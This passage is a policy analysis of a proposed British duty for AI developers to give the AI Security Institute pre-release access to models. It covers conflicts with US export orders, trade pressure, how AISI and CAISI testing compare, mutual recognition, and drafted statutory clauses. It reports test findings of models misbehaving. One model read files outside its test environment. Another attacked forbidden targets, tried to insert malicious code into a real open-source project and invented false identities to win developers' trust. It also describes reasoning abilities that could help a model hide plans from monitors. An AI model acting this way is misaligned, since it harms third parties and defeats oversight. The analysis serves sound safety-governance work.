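The June order stopped Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 to anybody in Britain, and a developer that isn't supplying a model there has no duty under the clause. The same applies to the period when only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The September request affected models meant for wider sale, but it had no legal force, so a developer could have obeyed the British Act without breaking American law. In a 1993 antitrust case against London reinsurers, the US Supreme Court similarly found no true conflict between British and American law, because the reinsurers could comply with both.

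Developers would face a real conflict only if a binding American order let them sell a model in Britain but barred them from letting AISI test it first. No such order has become public. It would be odd to justify one on security grounds, since it would let the British public use a model that British officials had not been allowed to test. American officials might still want such an order for a few weeks, so that American agencies could start fixing their own systems first.

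A British court would not treat the American order as a complete defence unless the Act made it one, but judges who have discretion do consider foreign prohibitions. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), an Iranian bank was suing the British government and argued that Iranian law made it a crime to disclose its customers' details. The Court of Appeal held that English judges could still order disclosure after weighing the real risk of prosecution against the importance of the documents. It upheld the order, with limits on who could see the information. A developer could make a stronger argument than the bank, because American prosecutors do enforce export law.

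American judges have also looked at how hard a company tried to comply. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that a lower court should not have dismissed a Swiss company's lawsuit over its failure to produce bank records. Swiss law forbade the company to produce them, and the justices found that it had made extensive efforts to get permission and was not at fault.

Parliament would do better to settle the matter in the Act than leave it to judges. It could exempt a developer whose own government forbids the test. The Investigatory Powers Act has a milder rule for British warrants that require a foreign company to help intercept messages, under which the law of the company's home country is a factor in deciding what is reasonably practicable. An exemption is fair to the company, but it would let the US government free American developers from a British safety law just by sending them a letter forbidding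 the test.

At the other extreme, Parliament could ban any untested model from Britain, whatever the reason for the missing test. AISI would then never be bypassed, but British hospitals and banks could lose a model indefinitely because of a quarrel between two governments. A delay is a compromise between the two. It could be added to the earlier clause like this:

> (7) A developer does not breach subsection (1) if a legally binding order of another state forbids the access, and the developer (a) tells the Institute about the order and its effect, (b) promptly applies for any licence that would allow the access, and (c) gives whatever access the order still permits.
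>
> (8) A developer that relies on subsection (7) must not supply the model in the United Kingdom until either the Institute has had 30 days' access or a minister permits the supply.

Only a "legally binding order" would excuse a developer, so a telephone call from the White House would not be enough. An "is informed" letter would protect the developer from a fine, but it would not let the developer launch in Britain untested. Paragraph (c) stops a developer from using a ban on sharing weights as a reason to refuse an ordinary API account. The minister's power in subsection (8) is for emergencies, such as when British defenders need a new model at once. It would also attract heavy lobbying, so the Act should require the minister to publish reasons for using it.

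None of this would persuade a company to defy a binding order from its own government. Executives of an American developer could go to prison for breaking export law, while the British clause carries only a civil penalty. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but when the US restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway. An American company would have even less reason to defy the US, since the competing law would be a foreign one.

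The two governments could prevent the conflict by agreement, as they did with police access to data. American law used to stop technology companies from handing the contents of messages directly to British police. Under an agreement in force since October 2022, companies may comply with British orders that meet its conditions. For AI, Commerce could promise in advance that no export order would apply to AISI's testers. It has already written an exception of this kind. According to Tech Policy Press, the 26 June letter covered the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees".

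### Trade threats and the technology deal

The administration can also pressure the British government directly. In a February 2025 memorandum against what he called overseas extortion of American companies, President Trump threatened tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden those companies unfairly, and to practices that might put their intellectual property at risk. He told officials to consider reopening investigations into the digital services taxes of countries including Britain. The administration could easily describe a law giving British officials access to unreleased American models as an unfair burden or a risk to intellectual property, even if the law applied equally to every developer.

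Such investigations use section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that American officials find unreasonable or discriminatory. In June 2021, after an investigation of Britain's digital services tax, the Biden administration announced a 25% tariff on about $887 million of British goods. It suspended the tariff immediately to allow time for negotiations and never collected it. A testing requirement would take no money from American companies, so the harm to them would be harder to calculate, but the president's advisers might not require a precise figure.

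The administration has also used technology cooperation as leverage. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It includes cooperation between AISI and CAISI on measuring what advanced models can do. The United States suspended the deal that December because American officials were frustrated with Britain's progress on wider trade issues, including the digital services tax and food standards. The governments later revived part of it. Britain could therefore lose American help with testing because of a trade dispute that has little to do with AI safety.

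### Does September count for or against a British duty?

One view is that these events rule out a British duty. Britain can't get an unreleased model from a server in Virginia if the US government objects, and a law that annoyed Washington could lead to tariffs as well as lost access. Diplomacy apparently restored access in under three weeks without any statute. British ministers have not made this argument explicitly, but it fits their caution about legislating. A duty might even make matters worse if it led American officials to order developers to withhold access when they would otherwise only have asked.

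The Commons business committee argued, more persuasively, that the events of September showed why consent isn't enough. Anthropic had worked with AISI for years and had involved it in testing Fable 5 only three months earlier. It still launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI, apparently because the US government had asked it to and no British law required otherwise.

A British duty to give AISI access would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to say no. For models they intended to sell in Britain, they could have told the National Cyber Director's office that British law required the access and no American law forbade it. American officials would then have had to let the tests go ahead or send a formal letter. Commerce had sent Anthropic such a letter in June, so the companies could not have ruled out another. But this one would have targeted an ally's safety testers, on a legal theory that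 Commerce's own advisory opinions contradict. The recipient could also have challenged it in court.

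## Do American tests already cover what a British duty would require?

The US government sees most new American models before AISI does, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can stop a release. A British minister could fairly ask why a developer should then go through a second set of tests in London. The argument that American testing makes a British duty redundant rests on five claims:

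- CAISI tests the models that people in Britain use.
- It looks for the dangers that Britain cares about.
- It finishes early enough for a developer to fix what it finds.
- Its tests are good enough to rely on.
- Britain sees the results.

All five have to be true, because even perfect tests would not help a minister who never learned the results. On the public evidence, CAISI does well on which models it tests and when, but the range and quality of its tests are harder to judge. The claim that Britain sees the results has the least support.

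### Which models have the two bodies tested?

CAISI covers the main developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It signed agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI works with most of the same companies and announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI.

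The public record on individual models has more gaps, as the table shows. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.

| Model and launch | AISI before launch | CAISI before launch | Public findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Google confirmed AISI's early access |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Yes | Unclear | AISI report on alignment |
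| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (restricted) | Unclear | Unclear | AISI report on hacking ability |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | AISI report on hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, or another US agency | Both governments helped to test safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 (restricted at first) | Unclear | Yes, before wide release | AISI report on an accident during later tests |
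| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (restricted) | No | Probably | A partner saw it read files outside its test environment |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, briefly | Probably | AISI findings in OpenAI's system card |

CAISI may well have tested the models marked "unclear", since it has completed far more evaluations than it has described. "Probably" is based on the White House official's statement that American review came first for every new frontier model. The evidence for GPT-5.6 is firmer. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). AlgeriaTech reported that CAISI's technical staff then tested it directly.

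The two bodies differ most in what they publish. AISI has reported on several named American models. The recent CAISI assessments that NIST lists are about Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and include American models only for comparison. So no recent American model has separate British and American reports to compare. The two institutes published reports on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, but they tested those models jointly.

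Publishing test results has practical value. In April 2026 AISI found that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general sale. Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. A British hospital could act on that information, whereas a secret American test would have helped it only if somebody had passed on a warning.

### Do they look for the same dangers?

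| Risk | AISI's public work | CAISI's public work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Hacking tasks and simulated networks, with results for American models | Results for Chinese models, and private tests of American ones |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Tests of models and of biological AI tools | A priority in private tests, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people |
| Loss of control | Sabotage, cheating, evading monitors and attacking forbidden targets | Guidance on incidents during training and testing |
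| Safeguards | Jailbreaks, and tests of developers' internal monitors | Security flaws in AI agents, and jailbreaks |
| Wider social effects | Persuasion, voting, fraud and work | Censorship by Chinese models |

CAISI's testing overlaps most with AISI's on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI may be better equipped for some of this work. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, that experts from across the government can take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. American testers can presumably check a model's answers against secret knowledge of real weapons and attacks. AISI can call on Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but the American government has many more specialists.

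The overlap looks smaller on loss of control. Developers try to catch misbehaving models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out. AISI tested how well this would work on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the results. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also obeyed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. A model with these abilities could more easily hide a plan from a monitor, although AISI did not test whether Astra did so.

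CAISI may run similar tests in private. But a minister can't assume it does, and American officials can change its priorities without consulting Britain.

The two programmes' work on social effects overlaps little. AISI has studied how chatbots persuade people and whether they misinform voters. CAISI measured how far the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking censors its answers, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. That finding does not help Britain to assess American products.

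However, this gap is a weak reason to require access before release. Social effects usually build up over months, and AISI can study most of them after launch with an ordinary customer account. Tests of hidden reasoning are a better reason for a duty because they need the developer's help.

### Are the American tests early and good enough?

CAISI generally tests models early enough. Under the June executive order, the government can have up to 30 days with a model before release, and OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6 only after the American review. CAISI has also tested models that developers had not released at all, which goes further than the British access clause proposed earlier.

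CAISI's testing does not always finish before launch. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. CAISI used that time to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found new security flaws, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarised OpenAI's account. AISI tested the product's safeguards against biological misuse. Because the two teams tested different things, neither test made the other redundant.

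The best public evidence of CAISI's quality comes from its work on Chinese models. Z.ai rated the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In a 21-page assessment, CAISI judged the model's overall ability to be closer to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. The ratings differ partly because CAISI also tested science, general knowledge and mathematics. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding. The assessment looks careful, but outsiders can't check whether CAISI is as careful, or as sceptical, with American companies.

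AISI's and CAISI's staff and funding are difficult to compare. AISI has over 100 technical staff and describes its funding only as "substantial", while NIST's May announcement gives neither a headcount nor a budget for CAISI. Their output is also hard to compare, because CAISI counted 40 evaluations, whereas AISI counted 30 models in the two years to 2025, and one model can go through several evaluations.

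The American system is clearly better able to act on test results. CAISI's parent department can use export controls, as it did in June, while AISI can only advise the developer and warn ministers.

### Does Britain see the results?

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and share access to models. They still cooperate, and published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. But it is unclear whether CAISI regularly sends AISI its findings on unreleased American models.

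The events of September make it hard to assume that American tests already cover what a British duty would require. The White House wanted time to secure American systems before AISI tested new models, so it would have had the same reason to hold back detailed results from American tests. Testers who work in classified environments may also need permission to share what they find.

Even if the US shared all its test results, it might attach conditions. Britain wants to work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers", according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work after it tested Claude Mythos. Britain would probably have to ask Washington before passing on American findings, but it can share its own when it chooses, subject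 to any promises it made to the developer.

### The case against testing twice

By the earlier estimate, running a second set of tests would occupy almost a quarter of AISI's technical staff, whom Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching. They want AISI to do more beyond pre-release testing, such as helping British testing firms to grow and researching how to identify and trace AI agents. Repeating CAISI's work would leave staff less time for these projects.

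Developers have to provide engineers and computing power twice, and may have to delay a launch. Two 30-day tests take 60 days if AISI must wait for CAISI to finish, but 30 if the tests run at the same time.

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm, so every additional round creates another chance of an accident. In the accident that AISI reported in August, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

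People sometimes learn almost nothing new from repeating a test. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the model got 55.8% right. SecureBio ran its own virology test and reported 57.8%, excluding questions that Astra refused to answer. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's result would raise it to about 60%. If AISI's work consisted mostly of checks like this, Britain would lose little by ending it.

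### When does a second test find something?

A second tester is more useful when it designs its own tests. OpenAI and AISI got quite different results when they each tested whether Astra, when stuck on a hard hacking exercise, would attack something it had no permission to touch.

OpenAI gave each model an authorised target and planted a vulnerable internal server nearby that it was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the server in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated how both models would handle 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra triggered 34 warnings of serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned, meaning it stayed closer to what its users and developers intended.

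AISI built simulations in which earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious action against outside targets. In some, it wrote harmful code for an open-source project and invented false identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra took malicious action in only 2 of 500 runs. AISI later reported that Astra took such action in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

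Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI's forbidden target was inside the test network, while AISI's were outside it. AISI also used other AI models to simulate everything Astra's tools did, and Astra often suspected the setting was fake. Astra might behave better or worse in a real setting. But someone who saw only OpenAI's planted-server test would have thought that Astra reliably left forbidden targets alone.

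The disagreement was between a company and a government, and CAISI might have found the same problem privately. So the example supports having a second tester with different methods, but it doesn't show that the tester has to be British.

A second safety test is more useful if its methods differ from the first. As a rough illustration, suppose AISI and CAISI each have a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. If they search independently, the chance that both miss it is 16%, compared with 40% for either alone. If they use the same tasks and software, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance that both miss it stays close to 40%. Some American evaluators already use AISI's Inspect software, which saves money but could lead several testers to miss the same flaws.

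Two bodies can also get different results because they tested different versions of a model. About a month after Mythos Preview's launch, AISI tested a newer version, which completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed it before. An American result from early April would have been out of date by mid-May, though CAISI could have updated it by testing again.

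Small samples also cause apparent disagreements. The newer version completed AISI's other simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a CAISI result of 4 in 10 would have been consistent with that.

One team also cannot finish all the testing. AISI did not have time to complete its tests of how well monitors could catch Astra during long tasks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days in total. If CAISI had already measured hacking ability and shared the results, AISI could have spent its time on the unfinished tests.

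### Where do British and American interests differ?

A model that can break into an American company's network can probably break into a British one, and instructions for making a toxin work in both countries. For these dangers, the quality of the tests matters more to Britain than which country runs them.

CAISI has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, evaluate AI before purchase. But nobody would expect CAISI to check whether a model gives correct advice on Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, or handles NHS patient records properly. British departments can run those checks when they buy a model, so the checks don't require a general testing duty. AISI's early access would be better used to simulate an attack on a network built like an NHS hospital's, because the hospital may need time to prepare.

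The two governments may also want to respond differently to the same finding. NIST lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's agreements. An official with that aim might be reluctant to delay an American model while a Chinese rival was catching up. If CAISI found a model unusually good at breaking into foreign networks, American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the details secret, while Britain would want to warn its companies. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the September request showed that the US government will put its own defences first.

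### Which duties could American work replace?

American testing would save developers little work under a British duty to notify. A developer that tells CAISI about a new model would still have to tell AISI, but copying AISI into the same e-mail would take almost no effort.

American tests could avoid much more duplicate work if Britain required developers to run prescribed tests and hand over the results. Where a developer has already tested a model's hacking or biological abilities for American officials, or paid a private evaluator to do so, Britain could accept those results instead of ordering the same tests. The law would still have to make the developer hand them over, and American secrecy rules might prevent the developer from sharing some of them. Britain would also have to order its own tests for risks the American tests didn't cover, particularly loss of control.

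A duty to give access is harder to replace. If AISI saw CAISI's results in time, it could shorten or skip some of its own tests of cyber and biological abilities. It would still need access to the model to check the version going on sale and to test for problems that CAISI had not looked for or not reported. At present AISI can't count on seeing CAISI's results, so American testing is not a substitute for access.

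American approval also cannot replace a British duty to wait for clearance. An American hold can protect people in Britain too, as when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June. But American officials could end a hold while British ministers still had doubts, or continue it after British testers were satisfied. If Parliament wanted a British minister or regulator to decide which models were safe enough for Britain, it would have to give them that power.

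## Could Britain accept American results or test jointly with the US?

Britain could make testing compulsory without having AISI do all of it. American testers might do part of the work, or AISI and CAISI might test models together. The arrangements differ in who runs the tests, who decides what the results mean for Britain, and how much information the two governments share.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who decides | What they share |
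|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Each country's body tests its own developers | The country that tested, and the other accepts its result | Sometimes only a certificate |
| Reliance | One country's body | Each country for itself | Findings, preferably with the evidence |
| Joint testing | Both bodies, under one plan | Each country for itself | Access, methods and results |

Suppose CAISI has tested a new American model and is satisfied with it. Under mutual recognition, AISI would have to accept that conclusion. Under reliance, AISI could accept CAISI's hacking results but decide that CAISI's loss-of-control tests were not thorough enough and run its own.

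Under mutual recognition, Britain would also give up some control and get little in return beyond goodwill. No American law requires developers to have their models tested, so the US has no requirement to waive for models that AISI has already tested.

### What have AISI and CAISI done together?

The two institutes signed a memorandum with modest aims in April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, they intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

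Two months later, AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the American institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. This is a rare public example of one government giving the other its findings on a new American model.

That autumn the two bodies, then called US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each body ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. US AISI used public collections of tasks, such as the hacking exercises in Cybench, while UK AISI's hacking tests included privately developed tasks. US AISI found that the model beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when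 it could use software tools. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch and published their report four weeks after it. They warned readers not to treat the report as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release.

In December 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way, with tests that CAISI called "separate but complementary". Because the tests were largely different, neither report shows whether the institutes would have got the same score on the same task.

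In 2025 the cooperation became less visible. Both institutes helped Anthropic strengthen its safeguards, but as far as the public record shows, they produced no further joint report on an unreleased American model.

Developers now often deal separately with CAISI in the US and AISI in Britain. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with CAISI on methods for provoking unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and workflows. Microsoft's agreement with AISI covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Microsoft has to support both programmes, although they seem to overlap.

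UK AISI and CAISI published a joint result in July 2026 for a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release on 16 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes published a single set of scores without saying which of them ran each test.

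AISI and CAISI can therefore agree on a plan and report quickly. But Kimi K3 was already public, and its developer was neither American nor British, so the two governments had little reason to disagree about access or secrecy.

### Do different testers get the same results?

The most direct evidence comes from a small exercise that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) organised in late 2024. The network's ten members are the EU and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same public tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B and met weekly to compare notes.

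On school maths problems, the American team scored the model at 96.4%, the British team at 94.8% and the Singaporean team at 89.9%. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had put the same worked examples in their prompts. When the three teams exchanged code and records, they found that their software read the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

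On a reading test, the American, British and Singaporean teams deliberately used different prompts. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions. The model scored 82.7 in their test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, though no team had made a mistake. If a law set a threshold of 80 for a dangerous ability, scores like these would put the model over it in the American test but under it in the other two.

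Tests of AI agents leave more room for disagreement because they involve more settings. The network ran some trial tests in July 2025. AISI led the part on hacking, and the United States did not take part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, reported that one change to the instructions cut a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks from 67.5% to 62%. On about half of those tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The testers also found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks, so the test itself may have caused some of the failures.

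Testers can also divide the work by expertise. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise in February 2025 on how test results vary by language, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) contains the full results, with separate analyses of nine languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili.

AISI and CAISI could probably bring their results close together if they saw each other's code and records, as the teams did with the maths problems. AISI would learn much less from a certificate or a single score from CAISI.

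### What did other industries need before they relied on foreign tests?

Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's laboratory data on the safety of chemicals if the tests meet a common standard. OECD test guidelines describe how to carry out each kind of study, and the principles of good laboratory practice cover matters such as staff and record-keeping. The need for such principles became clear in the 1970s, when American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had been inventing results.

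Governments inspect the laboratories in their own countries, and teams from other countries check how well they do it. Britain must accept a French study of a chemical's effects on rats if the laboratory followed the rules, but it can still interpret the study differently from France and ban the chemical.

Drug regulators took much longer to trust each other. The United States and the European Community agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's factory inspections, but American officials never finished checking the European inspectorates, and the plan stalled. The Americans tried again from 2014 by observing European inspectors' audits of one another's agencies. The two sides' manufacturing rules had to give equivalent protection but didn't have to be identical.

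The US recognised factory inspections by Britain and seven other countries in 2017, and by the last EU member in 2019. American officials agreed to share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets. Either side can still inspect a factory itself if it has a specific concern. Britain kept the arrangement after Brexit through its own agreement with the US.

The 1998 agreement also had an annex on medical devices, which never came into full operation. European assessment firms were supposed to check devices against American rules, and American assessors against European ones. The two sets of rules differed a good deal, and the joint exercises meant to build confidence apparently never involved enough assessors. Both sides went on requiring their own approvals.

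Aviation authorities have detailed, similar safety codes and decades of experience with each other, so they usually accept much of each other's work on a new aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of doing so. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in 2017 after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the checking, and European regulators accepted much of that work. The FAA had not fully understood a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and that system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

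Britain and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. European regulators then reviewed Boeing's changes themselves and let the aircraft fly again ten weeks after the FAA, with extra conditions. They had always been able to refuse an American approval, but in this case they did so only after the second crash.

The newest example is a nuclear reactor plan that the British and American governments announced in September 2025 alongside their technology deal. If one country's regulator has assessed a reactor design, the other can use that work in its own review, which the governments want completed within two years. The countries share international safety principles, but American rules are more prescriptive, while Britain asks companies to show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulators trust each other because they have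 long worked together, and each still makes its own licensing decisions.

The nuclear plan is too new for anyone to know how often the regulators will agree. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months, so British officials would need to check that its future assessments were as thorough as its old ones before continuing to rely on them.

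### Does AI testing meet these conditions?

AI testers have no equivalent of the OECD's test guidelines that covers the dangers that matter most. The international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first shared guidance in July 2026. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), mainly covers tests in which a model answers questions and software marks the answers. It leaves out jailbreaks, AI agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, and how to interpret results.

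AISI's most important tests of frontier models are mostly about those missing subjects. The network's members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

American testing is also voluntary. A developer can withdraw from the American framework, and officials can shorten a test without breaking any law, whereas a company that skips a required chemical study cannot sell the chemical. Britain could reasonably rely on a particular American test after seeing the evidence, but promising in advance to accept every CAISI result would be much riskier.

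AISI would also need to see results that CAISI keeps secret. Drug regulators can rely on each other's inspections because they exchange complete reports. Some of CAISI's findings may be classified, and AISI has its own reasons to keep some results secret, as with its biology results in 2024. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute has sensibly suggested publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. The two governments could still share the withheld parts with each other, since their intelligence agencies already exchange far more sensitive material.

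AI models also change much faster than aircraft or factories, so an American result should apply only to a named version and expire when the developer changes the model enough to require a new test.

Finally, each government has to trust the other to run dangerous tests safely. The accident AISI reported in August gives Washington a fair reason to ask questions. UK AISI admitted in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

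Besides tightening its own controls, AISI planned an independent review by METR, an American evaluator. If CAISI also accepted an outside review, such reviews could do for AI what visiting inspectors do for OECD laboratories.

Britain should not agree to mutual recognition yet, because so many of the conditions for it are missing. It could rely on individual American tests if AISI gets the evidence behind them. Joint testing requires less trust, because AISI's staff would help plan the test and could see how the Americans ran it.

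### A British duty that accepts American tests

California already has a law under which AI developers can meet a state requirement by following another government's rules. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it breaks Californian law if it fails to follow that standard. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

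This part of SB 53 covers incident reports, not tests, so Britain could not copy it directly. But it is a clever way to make voluntary American rules binding. Once a developer opts in, California can enforce guidance that federal officials could not.

Britain could use the same idea by adding these subsections to the access clause drafted earlier:

> (9) A developer may meet subsection (1) through a qualifying test if it tells the Institute beforehand. If it then fails to complete the test, it breaches that subsection.
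>
> (10) A qualifying test examines the version to be supplied and is either (a) a joint test by the Institute and a designated foreign body, under an agreed plan lasting no more than 30 days, or (b) a test by a designated foreign body, which sends the Institute a full report.
>
> (11) A full report contains the tasks, settings, records and results of the test, and lists the risks that the body did not test.
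>
> (12) Within five working days of receiving a full report, the Institute must accept it or require access for up to 15 more working days. If it does neither, the developer may supply the model. During those five days, the developer must let the Institute repeat a sample of the tests.
>
> (13) A minister may designate a foreign body for two years if the Institute certifies that the body's security is adequate and that its results agree with the Institute's own on shared tests. The minister must end the designation if either condition fails.

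The extra tests have a time limit. The first five working days and the 15 that follow add up to four weeks, slightly less than the 30 days of the ordinary British test, so a developer that used the American route would never wait longer after sending the report than if it had started again with AISI.

AISI would repeat a few tests on every model. If it did so only when it distrusted CAISI, each request to retest would look like an accusation, and officials might hesitate to make it. Retesting every model would also show whether the American results still held for the version going on sale in Britain.

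Britain could certify CAISI by having the two bodies run the same tasks on an open model, as they did with Llama. They would need several hundred attempts, since small samples leave wide margins of error. Until CAISI passed, developers would use the ordinary British test.

This remains a duty to give access, so the developer could still launch once the testing period ended, whatever AISI found.

### One model, three responses from Washington

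Take a model that is ready for testing on day 1. Its American developer wants to launch it everywhere on day 31.

If Washington cooperates, AISI and CAISI start testing together on day 1. CAISI tests for hacking and weapons risks, where it can use classified knowledge, and AISI concentrates on loss of control and safeguards. Both also run a small set of the same tasks to compare results. They finish on day 30, and the model launches in both countries the next day. Separate tests run at the same time would allow the same launch date. Joint testing mainly reduces the staff and computing power the developer needs, since its engineers support one plan instead of two.

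If the US government delays, the process looks more like what happened in September. American officials ask the developer to keep the model from AISI until CAISI has finished testing. On day 30, CAISI sends AISI a full report, and AISI repeats a sample of the tests. If AISI is satisfied, the model can launch in Britain on about day 37. If the report doesn't cover loss of control, AISI can ask for 15 more working days, which delays the launch to about day 58. An ordinary British test that started after the American one would have ended on about day 60. The arrangement therefore saves the developer about three weeks if the report satisfies AISI, but only about two days if AISI needs the extra time.

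The US test doesn't qualify if Washington refuses, a binding order forbids any British access, and CAISI sends a two-page summary saying that the model is safe. The summary isn't a full report, and AISI can't repeat a sample of the tests. Under the earlier rule for binding foreign orders, the model then stays out of Britain until AISI gets its 30 days or a minister allows the supply. In an emergency, the minister could reasonably decide that CAISI's assurance was better than nothing.

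### Would this give Washington control over British decisions?

Developers would probably prefer this arrangement to a purely British duty, since it could spare them a second full round of tests. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* described a similar plan, in which developers could test a model once and choose whether to share the results with a network of government institutes. The British version would be less attractive to developers because sharing would be compulsory and AISI could ask for more.

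The US government's reaction is harder to predict. The arrangement would let American officials test first when they insisted on it, and it would give CAISI's work formal standing in another country. The Straits Times described October's decision to allow British testing again as a sign of a softer line on international safety work.

Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Trump has said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. CAISI said in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. Officials who think this way may object to any foreign law that requires access to American models, even one that accepts American tests. Still, they would find it harder to call the law unfair to American companies if CAISI's tests could satisfy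 it.

Britain might keep the formal right to decide but depend on Washington for the evidence. American officials could finish a test late, leave out a danger that Britain cared about, or classify the most worrying result. The deadlines and the right to run further tests deal with the first two problems. The third is harder because AISI might not know that anything was missing. A rule requiring complete reports would help only if CAISI followed it, and if CAISI broke the rule, Britain could do nothing except end the designation.

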